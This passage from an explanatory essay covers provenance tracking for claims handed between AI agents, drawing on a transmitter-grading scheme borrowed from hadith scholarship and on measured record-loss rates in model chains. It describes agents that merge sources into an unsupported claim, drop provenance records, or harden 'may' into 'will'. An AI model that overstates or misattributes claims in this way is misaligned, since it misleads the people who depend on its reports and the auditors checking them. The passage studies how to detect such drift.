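- "All three sites will adopt the scheme", from the board minutes, status confirmed.

The agent writes, "The scheme will cut costs by 4.7% at all three sites." Neither source supports this. If the agent keeps only the second record, an unconfirmed saving becomes a confirmed one. If it lists both sources, both may appear to support the claim. The new claim needs links to both earlier claims and its own status, which should remain "unconfirmed" until somebody checks the claim.

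*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) borrows a rule from Islamic scholarship that would at least prevent the false upgrade. Scholars of hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, judged each report partly by its chain of transmitters. In Raja's system, each claim has a list of every source, program and model that handled it. The chain is normally only as reliable as its weakest member, and a missing step lowers its grade. Two chains count as independent support only if they share no members. But Raja defines a chain as a single sequence, so a merged claim would need several chains or a graph.

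Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with artificial faults added. The system held back every claim whose chain included a transmitter it had rejected. Audits graded three of the four transmitters correctly. The fourth had the highest fault rate but had handled too few claims to receive a grade. A faulty agent that a pipeline seldom uses could go undetected for the same reason.

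Agents can also damage the records. In Cao and Dou's five-model chain, Mistral returned a complete record only 64.6% of the time, so at most that share of the chains kept a complete record at every step. Granite, the next model, scored 99.93%, but that figure only measures whether it preserved the record it was given. In the one-model chains, the rates at the five steps were 90.5%, 84.3%, 91.9%, 93.6% and 91.5%. The share with a complete record throughout is therefore between 52%, if no chain failed twice, and 84%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible.

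A program outside the model could keep the record so that agents can't alter it, but an agent could still change the claim itself. If it turned "may" into "will", the record would still correctly name the pilot report as the source, even though the report wouldn't support the new claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* warns that current systems often treat a cited claim as a supported one. A check between agents could compare the new wording with the evidence before the next agent receives the claim.

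If the program also saved the wording at every hop, an auditor could see where "may" became "will". This would work even if the last agent had rewritten the whole letter, as long as each sentence could be matched to its record. But when somebody pastes the letter into an email, the records aren't included. The auditor then needs access to them and either a reference number beside each claim or a reliable way to match the claims by meaning.
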